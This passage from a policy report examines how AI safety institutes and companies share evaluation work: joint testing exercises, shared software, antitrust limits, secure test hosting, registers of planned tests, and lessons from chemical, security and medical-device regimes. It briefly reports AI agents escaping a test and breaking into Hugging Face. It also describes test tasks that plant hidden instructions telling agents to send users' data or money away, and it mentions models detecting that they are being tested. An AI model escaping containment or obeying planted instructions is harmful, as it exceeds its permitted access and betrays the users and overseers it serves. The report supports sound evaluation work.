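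It is harder to show that Anthropic's promise caused OpenAI's actions. OpenAI already had METR and Redwood inside the company in July, seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Altman said pacing the frontier had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), the companies were also discussing an industry standards body before 12 September, prompted by an essay Hassabis published in July.

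Both companies were reacting to an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. Amodei cited the attack in his essay, and it gave OpenAI an obvious reason to bring in outsiders. The attack could explain why both companies became more willing to accept evaluators, but not why Altman made his promise two and a half hours after Amodei's.

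Public pressure was growing too. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking the US government to help slow automated AI development, and an Anthropic researcher had resigned three days before the essay, warning about human extinction. Anthropic and OpenAI were also preparing to sell shares to the public. An analyst told TheWrap that investors were being asked to pay for Anthropic's reputation for safety. On the same day, Altman said he would delay OpenAI's share sale. California sued OpenAI over safety in the week that OpenAI announced the four agreements, but the lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted them, since OpenAI had said in October that it was already finalising the contracts.

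Companies may also have been preparing for regulation. In June, three months before the promises, Amodei called for mandatory outside testing of AI models, with a government agency able to block dangerous ones, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. In August the US government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models, according to NDTV. A company that expects compulsory evaluations has a reason to start early and help shape the rules. But the Trump administration has generally opposed heavy regulation, so this is probably a weaker explanation than the incidents and the public pressure.

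The most plausible account is that the incidents and public pressure made both companies ready to accept embedded evaluators, and that Amodei's example influenced the timing and wording of Altman's promise. The example seems to have had less influence on the access OpenAI granted two months later. The idea that companies match one another's commitments would be more convincing if one company gave evaluators wider access and its rivals soon did the same without another incident, lawsuit or White House meeting in between.

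## How do joint testing and shared methods reduce repeated work?

Sharing a test saves the most work when the test takes a lot of effort to build but little to run. One organisation can write the questions, scoring rules and software, and the others only have to run them on new models. Government institutes have tried this in three joint exercises since 2024. The exercises clearly improved the institutes' methods but probably saved little work at the time. AI companies share less publicly, partly because of competition law, trade secrets and the danger of publishing some test content.

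### An international network of institutes

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the Network now focuses on the science of testing, and the UK is coordinating its work in 2026.

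The three joint testing exercises coincided with meetings in San Francisco, Paris and Vancouver, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | Repeated as a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | US, UK, Singapore | Maths and reading questions, by all three |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore (languages), UK (hacking) | Japanese and Mandarin tests, by Japan and Australia |
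| July 2025 | Two main models in each half, all unnamed | Singapore (fraud and data leaks); UK, EU and Australia (hacking) | Grading of English answers, by Australia, Japan and South Korea |

### One maths test, three scores

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone can download. Their technical staff met weekly and recorded the settings and instructions they chose. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The members wanted to practise working together, so they didn't mind that some of the public question sets were too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

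One of these sets, GSM8K, consists of school maths problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples first, and the US and Singapore used the same eight. Singapore still scored the model at 89.9%, the UK at 94.8% and the US at 96.4%. The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They found that their software extracted the model's final answer in different ways, and that they had given the model different amounts of space for its reasoning. After corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

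Singapore would probably have reported a score six points too low if it had tested alone. Running the same test three times was therefore useful, even though it looked like duplicated work. An error of that size hardly matters on a school maths test, but it could matter a lot if a model were close to a danger threshold.

Scores on a set of reading questions, some of them unanswerable, ranged from 73.3 for the UK team to 82.7 for the US team, though nobody had made a mistake. The US team had spent longer improving its instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, which the other two teams had not. An institute that wants to use another's score instead of running the test itself therefore needs to know how hard the testers tried to get good answers.

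### Ten languages and one main tester

The second exercise divided the work more clearly. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members translated 699 English prompts from existing collections into nine other languages, from French to Telugu. The prompts tested whether a model would help with crimes or violate privacy or intellectual property, and whether it could be jailbroken. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute then graded the answers in one to three languages that its staff knew. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, 2025) names five outside research groups that contributed expertise to Australia's share of the work.

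Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests to see whether running the models on different systems changed the results. The other eight languages had only one main tester, though Singapore ran the English tests three times to check that the results were consistent.

The UK ran two sets of hacking tasks, one supplied by France, and Japan and South Korea translated tasks into their own languages. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members had learned from the first exercise to agree on their instructions to the model before testing, which sped up the review and saved time they might otherwise have spent reconciling results. This is the most direct evidence that the exercises saved work, but the Network doesn't say how much time they saved.

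The exercise also produced results that no single institute could easily have obtained. Safeguards were slightly weaker in languages other than English, and expert speakers found errors in the automatic grading, especially for languages such as Telugu and Farsi.

### Agents, fraud and hacking

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists every member except the US as a participant. The members split the exercise into two strands, one led by Singapore and the other by the UK.

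Singapore's strand covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Each language had 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests that led the agent to a file with hidden instructions to send the user's data or money to a stranger. Most of the tasks came from seven public collections, and Kenya wrote ten new ones. The members translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu.

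Singapore ran all of these tasks on a large closed model and a smaller open one. The larger model behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller one in about 23%. Two other AI models graded the results, as did staff at the institutes. In response to feedback from the second exercise, Singapore kept the automatic grades off the human graders' main sheets so that the graders would not be influenced by them.

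UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the two grading models disagreed with the human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were usually more lenient. Institutes that relied on automatic grades alone would have saved a lot of labour but, by the human graders' standard, misjudged about a quarter of the tasks. Dividing the human grading by language was a better way to save work.

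Two institutes also ran their own variations. France's institute tested a different model and rewrote the instructions for the grading models. South Korea's compared models of different sizes and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

In the UK's strand, the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models, E and F, on 119 hacking tasks. They first ran baseline tests to make sure their set-ups were consistent, allowing ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens, or pieces of text, per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings, including the temperature, the token limit, the instructions and the available tools. The institutes also divided the analysis between them, with help from Canada, Kenya and South Korea.

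The differences between sites were therefore mostly deliberate. Seah and colleagues group the results by model and setting, not by institute, so readers can't check, as they could for GSM8K, whether the three sites got the same score on the same test.

Some findings could save later testers money. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes, and running more than five attempts per task made the results only slightly more certain. Stopping at five would roughly halve the cost of such a test. But Seah and colleagues warn that more capable models may need higher limits. Some of GPT-6 Astra's successful attacks took many hours, so the limit that was enough in 2025 may be too low for today's leading models.

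Dividing the analysis may have made mistakes harder to catch. In the detailed results, Model E did worse at higher temperatures and Model F was largely unaffected, but the list of key findings swaps the two models. UK AISI repeats the swapped version in its public summary. The chapters by Canada and France also give different English pass rates for the larger model, 57.1% and 60%.

### Did the exercises save work?

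Suppose $N$ organisations need the same test. It takes $F$ days to build and $r$ days to run on one model, and working together takes $k$ days of meetings and other coordination. If they work separately, they spend $N(F+r)$ days. If they build the test together and each runs it on a different model, they spend $F + Nr + k$, so they save

$$(N-1)F - k.$$

In a hypothetical example, four organisations need the same test, which takes 60 days to build and five days to run. Working separately, they would spend 260 days in total. If they built the test once and each ran it, they would spend 110 days, including 30 on coordination. If the test took only five days to build, they would spend 40 days separately and 55 together, so cooperation would waste time.

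The second exercise mainly made a new test possible, which is a good reason to cooperate, but not the same as avoiding duplication. The members produced more than 6,000 translated prompts. If each of the nine participants listed in the full report had prepared the whole set alone, they would have translated about 54,000 in total. But it's unlikely that Kenya would have tested models in Korean on its own, or that Japan would have tested them in Kiswahili.

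The members repeated less work over successive exercises. In the first, three institutes ran the same questions. In the second, one institute ran most of the language tests, and by the third, the institutes were mostly changing different settings. This order is sensible because it is safer to rely on one tester after learning why several testers disagree.

Coordination probably took substantial work. The third exercise ran from April to July, according to Korea AISI, and involved long discussions about which parts of the translated software to leave in English. Companies often give outside testers only days with a new model, so institutes couldn't organise an exercise like this from scratch for each release.

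The exercises also avoided the tests that institutes most need before a release. They relied mostly on public questions, the first two used open models, and the members said that safety results were not the main aim. It is fair to judge the exercises by the methods and materials they produced. For example, the second exercise's question sets are public, so an institute that wants to test another model in Farsi doesn't have to translate them again.

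### What the members agree on, and what they don't

The members met again in San Diego in December 2025, and UK AISI published their conclusions in February 2026. They agreed on eight principles:

- Decide what an evaluation is for before building it.
- Report methods in enough detail for others to repeat the work.
- Match the settings to the purpose, whether that is a model's best performance or ordinary use.
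- Check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts.
- Describe each evaluation separately.
- Make the main findings clear to non-specialists.
- State the uncertainty, and design tests whose results apply outside the test.
- Consider different languages and cultures.

The second principle does the most to reduce repeated work, because an institute can't rely on or build on a result without knowing how the testers got it. Members left open whether every evaluation needs a theory of how harm would occur, what evaluators should test first, what they should share, how flexible report templates should be, and how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone.

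Deciding what to test first matters most for avoiding duplication. Even if every institute follows all eight principles, they can all run the same high-quality test and leave another undone.

The Network completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers choosing question sets, making results comparable, getting the best performance from a model, and keeping logs. Three members also published their own answers to the open questions. France's institute advised evaluators with limited resources to start with quick tests and to ask which results would change a decision. This would reduce unnecessary testing, but it gives an institute no information about what the other nine are doing.

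The February and July posts describe workshops and guidance but no fourth exercise. *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* (Werner, January 2026) reported that two members, the Korean and Singaporean institutes, had in the meantime jointly tested whether agents leak sensitive data during routine work when nobody is attacking them.

### Joint tests before release

The closest cooperation on unreleased models has been between the UK and the US. In late 2024 their institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Each institute ran its own tests on subjects such as biology and hacking, and they published the results together. The tests produced complementary evidence about the same dangers instead of duplicate results.

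This arrangement depends on both institutes having the model at about the same time. In May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reported new agreements that let the US institute, CAISI, test companies' models before and after release. In September, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* adds that Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 without giving access to any organisation outside the US.

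Testing one after the other could have prevented duplication if the US had shared its results, because the UK could then have focused on what CAISI had not tested. The reported request did not include a promise to share them. Without the results, the UK would have had less time to test and would still not have known which tests to skip.

The UK regained access in October. The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that UK AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how long any agreement with the US would last and told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

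The EU had a similar experience in June. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos after weeks of negotiation, but the EU lost the offer days later because of a US export control directive. Even when institutes plan joint tests well in advance, they can't rely on having the model when testing starts.

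### Shared software and its mistakes

Open test software saves work even when its users have no contact with each other. The UK's institute publishes Inspect and Singapore's publishes Moonshot, two programs for running tests and recording the results. In the third exercise, the hacking strand used CAISI's version of the Cybench tasks, although the US did not take part. The other institutes could download CAISI's code instead of writing their own.

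Mistakes in shared software also spread to everyone who uses it. In the third exercise, the instructions for one Intercode hacking task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually named "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues found that this error alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search also found signs of problems with the test environment in 13% of Model E's failed attempts on the Intercode tasks and 40% of Model F's. Some of these attempts might have failed anyway, but the test probably made both models look less capable than they were.

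If a wrong file name in a shared test makes models fail, every organisation that uses the test will underestimate its model in the same way, and the agreement between their results will look reassuring. Once somebody corrects the file name, though, nobody else has to find the error. Shared tests therefore need a maintainer who collects corrections, and users who read some transcripts before they trust the score.

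Thurnherr (2025) warns in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* that institutes that try to avoid all duplication could create a research "monoculture", in which everyone depends on the same methods. A reasonable compromise is to share what nobody gains from rewriting, such as software for logging results, and to keep some independently written tasks and scoring rules. Scoring the same transcripts under different rules costs far less than running a second laboratory trial.

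Larger groups can develop methods together too. The US standards agency, NIST, has a consortium of about 280 organisations, with groups on testing, measurement, and chemical and biological security. But FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. A test developer outside the consortium can't tell what its members have already done, and may repeat it.

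### Sharing among companies

AI companies can share safety work through the Frontier Model Forum. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The members' information-sharing agreement, announced in March 2025, is voluntary, and few details of how it works are public.

The agreement could save the most work when companies share failed experiments, which they are least likely to publish. If Anthropic has spent three months on a monitoring method that doesn't work, it could send OpenAI a short private note so that OpenAI doesn't try the same method.

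The Forum also has an AI Safety Fund, which supports independent research. With a shared fund, companies can pay for one study instead of each commissioning its own. The Forum's joint laboratory study with Sentinel Bio follows the same approach for research that is expensive to repeat. A shared study saves less work if some companies can't see the results, because they may still have to run the study themselves.

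An evaluator that works with several companies can reuse its tests without any agreement between the companies and without showing one company's model to another. METR, for example, worked across several developers for its frontier risk report of May 2026, and it has also tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 and worked inside OpenAI. In the earlier example with four organisations, an evaluator would need 60 days to build the test and 20 to run it, plus time to negotiate access with each company.

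This arrangement is better at preventing repeated tests than repeated research. METR may learn at one company that a method has failed, but confidentiality rules could stop it from telling the next company.

### Competition law

Competition law restricts agreements between rivals because companies that cooperate too closely can harm their customers. Felstead identifies four concerns about cooperation on AI safety: limiting output, fixing prices, dividing up markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information.

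The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If OpenAI and Google write a set of virology questions together, they have little reason to discuss prices or customers. If they agree to stop developing models that pass a danger threshold, they are limiting what they produce, even if they have an excellent reason. Sharing test results falls in between, because an unreleased model's score can show a rival how capable the model is and perhaps when it will go on sale.

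Legal uncertainty can discourage even lawful cooperation. In 2024, Anthropic asked US regulators for guidance on which kinds of safety coordination are permissible. US agencies used to have joint guidelines accepting that collaboration between competitors can benefit consumers, but Felstead describes these as their position only until 2024. A company's lawyers may reasonably prefer that it repeat a rival's experiment rather than take the legal risk of cooperating.

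Felstead proposes combining official guidance with changes to the law. Congress could use existing laws for information sharing and joint research as the basis for safe harbours, which are rules that protect specified kinds of cooperation. A narrow safe harbour could cover test methods, jailbreaks and safety incidents but exclude prices, customers and release dates. This would remove much of the uncertainty without giving companies an excuse to avoid competing.

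Until then, companies can work through an intermediary such as the Forum, which passes on safety information without the commercial details. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, since rivals can also collude through a third party. The law still allows some direct cooperation, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they tested each other's models in 2025.

### Trade secrets and dangerous test content

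Institutes rely on companies for access, and if an institute passes a company's secrets to nine other institutes, the company may stop cooperating unless the law requires it to. Thurnherr proposes that before the UK or US institute shares something with the Network, it should ask whether a leak could help someone build more capable AI or otherwise threaten national security, and whether the information is sensitive or proprietary. The answers sort information into three groups according to how much trust sharing it requires. The last column of the table applies this framework to repeated work.

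| Group | Examples | What others could avoid repeating |
|---|---|---|
| "No brainers": share by default | Test software, evaluation standards, research plans, definitions of AI incidents | Writing software and standards; starting a project that another institute has planned |
| "Gray area": decide case by case | Early research findings, detailed test methods, results shared after a model's release | Failed experiments, test design, later tests of the same model |
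| "High trust": don't share with the whole Network by default | Results and model access before release, reports of cyber incidents at companies, model weights | Tests in the last days before release |

The joint exercises mostly stayed within the first group, with some results on public models from the second. The third would save the most work for institutes that are short of time, because a second institute could use results that arrive before release to decide which tests to skip. Thurnherr suggests that institutes might still share such information with particular allies, as the UK and US did in their joint tests.

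The framework also assumes that the UK and US institutes both have information that other members lack. In September 2026, however, the UK, like the other members, briefly had to wait for models that the US could already test. Thurnherr expected such changes and said the framework would need frequent revision.

Dangerous test content is harder to share than trade secrets because a leak can cause harm beyond one company. A detailed method for getting a model to help with a weapon can also help an attacker. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible about an evaluation's purpose and methods, but would withhold biological, chemical and hacking datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. Other evaluators can then copy the design but still have to write their own dangerous questions.

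Secure evaluation infrastructure could reduce this remaining duplication. The second edition of the Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls for secure access for independent third parties, to support tests that still work when a model may detect that it is being tested. This statement of research priorities, which had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also argues that companies and countries can often share research on managing AI's risks with little or no loss of competitive advantage, at least outside areas of sensitive intellectual property.

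A NIST programme that began in July 2026 shows how a secure testing service could work. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, one organisation submits a private set of questions and another submits a model. NIST runs the model on the questions, reports the results and keeps the questions out of any model's training data. The first tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, not dangerous capabilities.

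The same arrangement could work for the 60 unpublished questions on biological weapons that OpenAI wrote with Gryphon Scientific. OpenAI could give the questions to a secure host, and Google could submit a model and receive a score, without Google seeing the questions or OpenAI seeing the model. Google would not have to write its own set, and the questions would be less likely to leak into training data.

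A score alone would not be enough, though. Researchers found the wrong file name in the hacking test by reading the transcripts, and Google could not read transcripts that contained the secret questions. The host would need its own biologists to look for faulty questions and grading errors, and Google would need a way to challenge a surprising result. Holding several companies' models and a collection of dangerous questions in one place would also make the host an attractive target for thieves. It would be safer to leave each model on its developer's computers and send the questions there encrypted, but the host would then have to make sure that the developer could not read them.

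## Can organisations divide the work or rely on each other's results?

Joint testing saves work when organisations agree on a method and share the materials. They could save more if each ran different tests and accepted the others' results. Organisations can already divide the work of building tests, and a register of planned tests would help. Accepting results is harder because AI models change every few months, and so do the best ways to test them. Governments have accepted one another's evidence on chemicals, security products and medical devices for years. Those arrangements suggest that reliance works best when it is narrow in scope and each government still makes its own decision.

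### Specialising

Two institutes can gain from specialising even if one is faster at everything. Suppose institute A needs 10 days for a hacking test and 20 for a manipulation test, while institute B needs 30 and 25. If each runs both tests, they spend 85 days in total. If A tests hacking and B tests manipulation, they spend 35. A could run both tests alone in 30 days, but with B's help both results are ready after 25, which matters if the model comes out on day 26.

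Specialising has drawbacks that these numbers don't measure. An institute that stops testing for hacking eventually loses the staff who could judge another organisation's hacking report. Relying on a specialist also depends on the specialist having access to the model. If the international network had left all its hacking tests to UK AISI, every member would have been affected in September 2026, when it temporarily lost access to the latest models. It would be safer for at least two institutes, in different countries, to test for each serious risk.

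Organisations that specialise may still leave some risks uncovered. Evaluators tend to choose work that suits their skills or pleases their funders, and progress is easier to show on some risks than on others.

### A consortium that assigns evaluations

*An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a central body to fill gaps in evaluators' coverage of risks. In its example, half the evaluators study deception and none studies long-horizon planning or the concentration of power. The consortium would make sure that at least one organisation was working on each important risk, and that there were enough evaluators to test every model that needed it.

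A developer would apply to the consortium before training a model. The consortium would classify the model as "frontier" or "fringe", mainly by how much computing is used to train it. Fringe models resemble those that evaluators already understand, so established tests would be enough, and some might be automated. This would free the best evaluators to look for unexpected abilities in frontier models. The consortium would assign each risk to evaluators accredited to assess it, and each evaluator would recommend approving or rejecting the model. If an evaluator found a dangerous new ability, the consortium would quickly warn other evaluators and developers.

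The consortium would also set prices. If hacking tests paid much more than manipulation tests, too many evaluators would specialise in hacking, and a higher price for manipulation tests would draw some of them back. But competition law usually forbids price-setting. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accept that US antitrust law covers non-profits too, but suggest an exception might be possible.

As Bolton and Farrell's model suggests, the consortium would be better at assigning standard tests than at choosing who should invent new ones.

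Keeping the consortium independent would also be difficult, because developers would probably have to be members and might fund it as well. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that members with conflicts of interest could take part without voting on decisions or standards. They do not settle how the consortium should be funded.

Assigning tests wouldn't give evaluators more time with each model. The consortium would help more if its members could jointly refuse to endorse a release when they had inadequate access to the model, or if the law required the consortium's approval for releases. Three years after the proposal, no body with these powers seems to exist.

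### A register of planned tests

A public register would be easier to set up, because evaluators would still choose their own work. Each entry would name the model or type of model, the question, the general method, the people responsible and the delivery date. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reported that evaluators in 2023 had no public forum for sharing such information and relied on personal contacts and published papers.

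Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 April, and two teams want to test whether it helps novices make chemical weapons. The test takes 14 days.

1. On 1 March, team A registers the test. It promises a working pilot by 10 March and a report by 24 March.
2. On 3 March, team B registers a plan for the same model and question. The register's manager tells both teams that day.
3. The teams compare methods. If the methods differ enough, both tests go ahead. If they are the same, B can drop out, take on a part that A has left out, or run a deliberate replication without seeing A's results. Here, B agrees to be the reserve.
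4. On 10 March, A has no pilot, so its claim lapses. A hands over its task files, and B delivers the report on 24 March.

The early checkpoint is essential because if nobody had asked about A's progress until 24 March, only eight days would have remained for a 14-day test.

Keeping a second team in reserve takes less work than having both teams run the test. If each team delivers 70% of the time, independently of the other, running both gives a 91% chance that at least one delivers. Starting the reserve only when the first team fails gives the same 91% with an average of 1.3 attempts instead of two, provided that failures show up at the checkpoint.

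If there is no reserve, the manager should mark the test as open again, so that funders can see the gap and offer to pay for it. A consortium could assign tests that are still open after a set date. The register should also record why a team failed to deliver, because an evaluator who never received the model is not to blame. A team that repeatedly abandons tests for other reasons should lose the right to claim more.

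A register prevents duplicated work only if people consult it. Most of the smaller hydroxychloroquine trials described earlier were added to public registers when the first large trial was already listed. Funders could require applicants to search the register, and developers could check it before giving two teams access for the same purpose.

Evaluators often have too little notice to register a test of a particular model. They could instead register the tests they are building, since building them takes most of the time spent on an evaluation and doesn't require the model. This would also avoid revealing a company's release date. The register's manager would have to hold the exact tasks privately, because a developer could use a detailed public entry to train its model for the test.

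### What must match before one result replaces another

With a register, organisations can avoid running the same test, but only if those that don't run it can use the result. Mutual recognition goes further because each party agrees to accept evaluations made under another party's rules. In both cases, the earlier evaluation has to cover the question the later organisation would have investigated.

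| What must match | When the result may not carry over |
|---|---|
| Model version | The company trained the model further after the test |
| Safeguards | The tested version had filters that the released version lacks, or the reverse |
| Access | The tester had too little time, or could not see the model's reasoning |
| Method | The tester used weaker prompts or tools than a determined attacker would |
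| Date | Better methods have appeared since, or the questions have leaked into training data |

Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that Meta tested whether Llama 3 would produce harmful content when asked. The test did not account for the fact that anyone can download the model and cheaply train its safeguards away. The result might be useful to a company that runs the unmodified model on its own computers, but it is little use to a government worried about people who modify it.

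Methods are harder to compare from a short report. Paskov and colleagues recommend documenting the input data, code, hardware, software versions, prompting techniques, statistical analysis and random seed, a number that lets a later tester reproduce a program's random choices. These details matter because rewording a question can change a model's score substantially, and even the same test can give noticeably different scores from run to run.

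An evaluation becomes outdated when the model changes. Further training can add a dangerous skill or make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. A model can also become more dangerous without further training if the company connects it to new tools or gives it more computing time per question.

Reassuring results usually go out of date sooner than alarming ones. If an evaluator gets a model to write a working attack, that model can still write it next year, but if the evaluator fails, somebody with a better prompt may succeed next month. Institutes could therefore rely fairly freely on each other's findings that a model is dangerous, and put an early expiry date on findings that a model is safe.

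### What the laws say about reuse

The EU has the most detailed provisions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. A company that signs its safety chapter must assess a model's most serious risks before selling it in the EU, but it need not repeat parts of the model's earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". It must update the assessment if, for example, further training or new tools materially change what the model can do. A serious incident involving a similar model or a major improvement in testing methods can also require an update. If the company changes the model deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

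For its most capable models, the company must also send the EU's AI Office an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model hasn't changed or if a more capable model will replace it within a month.

A company can also reuse the assessment of one model for another. Suppose it has fully assessed a large model, found the risks acceptable and reported this to the AI Office, and then makes a smaller version. For each risk, it checks that the smaller version creates no materially different way for harm to happen, scores no more than trivially higher on quick tests, and has no other known feature that would materially increase the risk. If the smaller version passes, the company does not need outside evaluators to test it for that risk. If the large model later stops qualifying as a safe comparison, the company has six months to find another comparison model or complete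 the work it skipped.

In principle, a company could compare its model with a competitor's. But it must know enough about the competitor's model, and the Code assumes it does only if it could fully assess that model, which requires the model's parameters, among other things. Google is unlikely to have this information about a closed OpenAI model. The rule therefore mostly reduces repeated work within a company.

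The Code does not require the AI Office to accept an evaluation that another government has accepted. It also does not require outside evaluators to be European, so a company could use one evaluation for its US and EU releases if the work met the Code's standards. SecureBio's four days with GPT-6 Astra might not be enough, because the Code suggests that at least 20 business days are appropriate for most risks and methods.

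The three American state laws make it fairly easy to reuse evaluations, but they don't establish a system for exchanging audits. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far third-party evaluators were involved, which they can do in an ordinary system card. It also lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting safety incidents, but this doesn't extend to evaluations.

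New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 follow much of California's model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the Illinois law closely tracks those of California and New York in its definitions, thresholds and structure. A developer should therefore be able to use much of the same evidence in all three states, although none formally recognises another's approval.

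Illinois also requires an independent audit every year. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that this requirement begins in 2028, a year after most of the law takes effect. New York's legislature originally passed a similar requirement, but later negotiations removed it, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). California's law doesn't require an audit either, so neither state mandates one that Illinois could accept.

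The Illinois audit also has a different purpose from a model evaluation. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes it as an audit of compliance with the law. An auditor could use a SecureBio report as evidence that a developer had carried out a promised biology test, but the report could not show whether the developer had kept its other promises. It is unclear whether Illinois would accept an audit made for another government, but such an audit would at least have to cover the same duties.

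This question will become more urgent if other governments require audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a draft federal bill that would require large developers to hire licensed verification organisations, and a Virginia law that requires officials to study a similar system. If five governments each audited six developers every year, they would carry out 30 audits. Sharing one audit per developer would reduce that to six. Even if each shared audit took twice as long because it had to cover five sets of rules, the total work would fall by 60%.

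### Chemicals: accepting data but not decisions

Since 1981, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has had a system called Mutual Acceptance of Data for sharing chemical safety tests. If a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the OECD's agreed methods and quality rules, the other members must accept the data, so a company doesn't have to repeat an expensive animal study for each country. Several non-members, including India, Brazil and South Africa, have joined too. The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety programme, of which this system is a central part, saves governments and companies more than €309 million a year, though this may be generous because the OECD was assessing its own work.

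Governments accept the data but decide for themselves what to do about the chemical. One country can ban a pesticide that another allows, even if both use the same study. This freedom makes it politically easier to rely on a foreign laboratory's results. National inspectors check the laboratories, and experts from other countries check the inspectors.

AI institutes could copy this by sharing transcripts and scores while leaving each government to decide whether the risk is acceptable. But old results are easier to reuse for chemicals than for AI models, because chemicals stay the same. A study from 1995 may have used poor methods by today's standards, but it tested the same molecule that a company sells now.

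### Security products: why countries narrowed the agreement

The Common Criteria, an international standard for checking the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards, is a closer comparison because these products do change. About 30 countries belong to an arrangement for recognising one another's certificates. The standard has seven levels of assurance, and the original arrangement covered the lowest four.

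In 2014 the members narrowed the range of certificates they recognise. They now recognise certificates based on requirements that experts from several countries have written together for a type of product. For other products, they generally recognise only certificates at the lowest two levels.

The members stopped recognising each other's higher-level security certificates because certificates at the same level were hard to compare. The level showed how thoroughly a laboratory had examined a product, but manufacturers could largely choose which security claims it examined, so two firewalls could have the same level after tests of different features. Higher levels also took longer, cost more and depended more on each laboratory's judgement. The members wanted comparable, reproducible results at a reasonable cost. A smaller group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels among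 themselves.

The same thing could happen in AI if governments recognised a general label such as "independently evaluated". The label could cover both an evaluator that spent a month trying to get a model to design a pathogen and one that ran a public question set in an afternoon. It would be safer to start by recognising results on one narrow test, such as a specified set of hacking tasks with agreed tools and limits.

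The arrangement also shows how to deal with updates. A certificate covers a particular version of a product. If the manufacturer makes a small change, it can submit an analysis of that change, but a major change requires a new evaluation. Certificates also leave the current list after five years. A time limit would be useful for AI models too, though five years would be far too long.

### Medical devices: one audit for five regulators

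The Medical Device Single Audit Program is closer to the Illinois law because it examines companies' procedures. Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States belong to it. After a trial from 2014 to 2016, they began using a single audit to check whether a manufacturer meets the requirements of every member country where it sells its devices. Approved private organisations carry out the audits every year in a three-year cycle. They grade problems on a common scale from 1 to 5 and must tell the regulators about the most serious ones within five working days.

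The five countries rely on the audits to different degrees. Since 2019, Canada has required an audit from manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices. The US regulator accepts an audit in place of a routine inspection, but still carries out its own inspection when it suspects a particular problem. Regulators also assess the private auditors and sometimes watch them work. Governments that joined a shared AI audit could keep similar powers, including the power to investigate incidents.

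| System | What members accept | Who checks the testers | What each government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | Data from agreed test methods | National inspectors, whom foreign experts review | Its decision about the chemical |
| Security products | Certificates within a narrow scope | National certification bodies, which other members review | Its purchasing rules and exceptions for national security |
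| Medical devices | One audit of a manufacturer's procedures | The regulators | Its approval of devices and the right to inspect |

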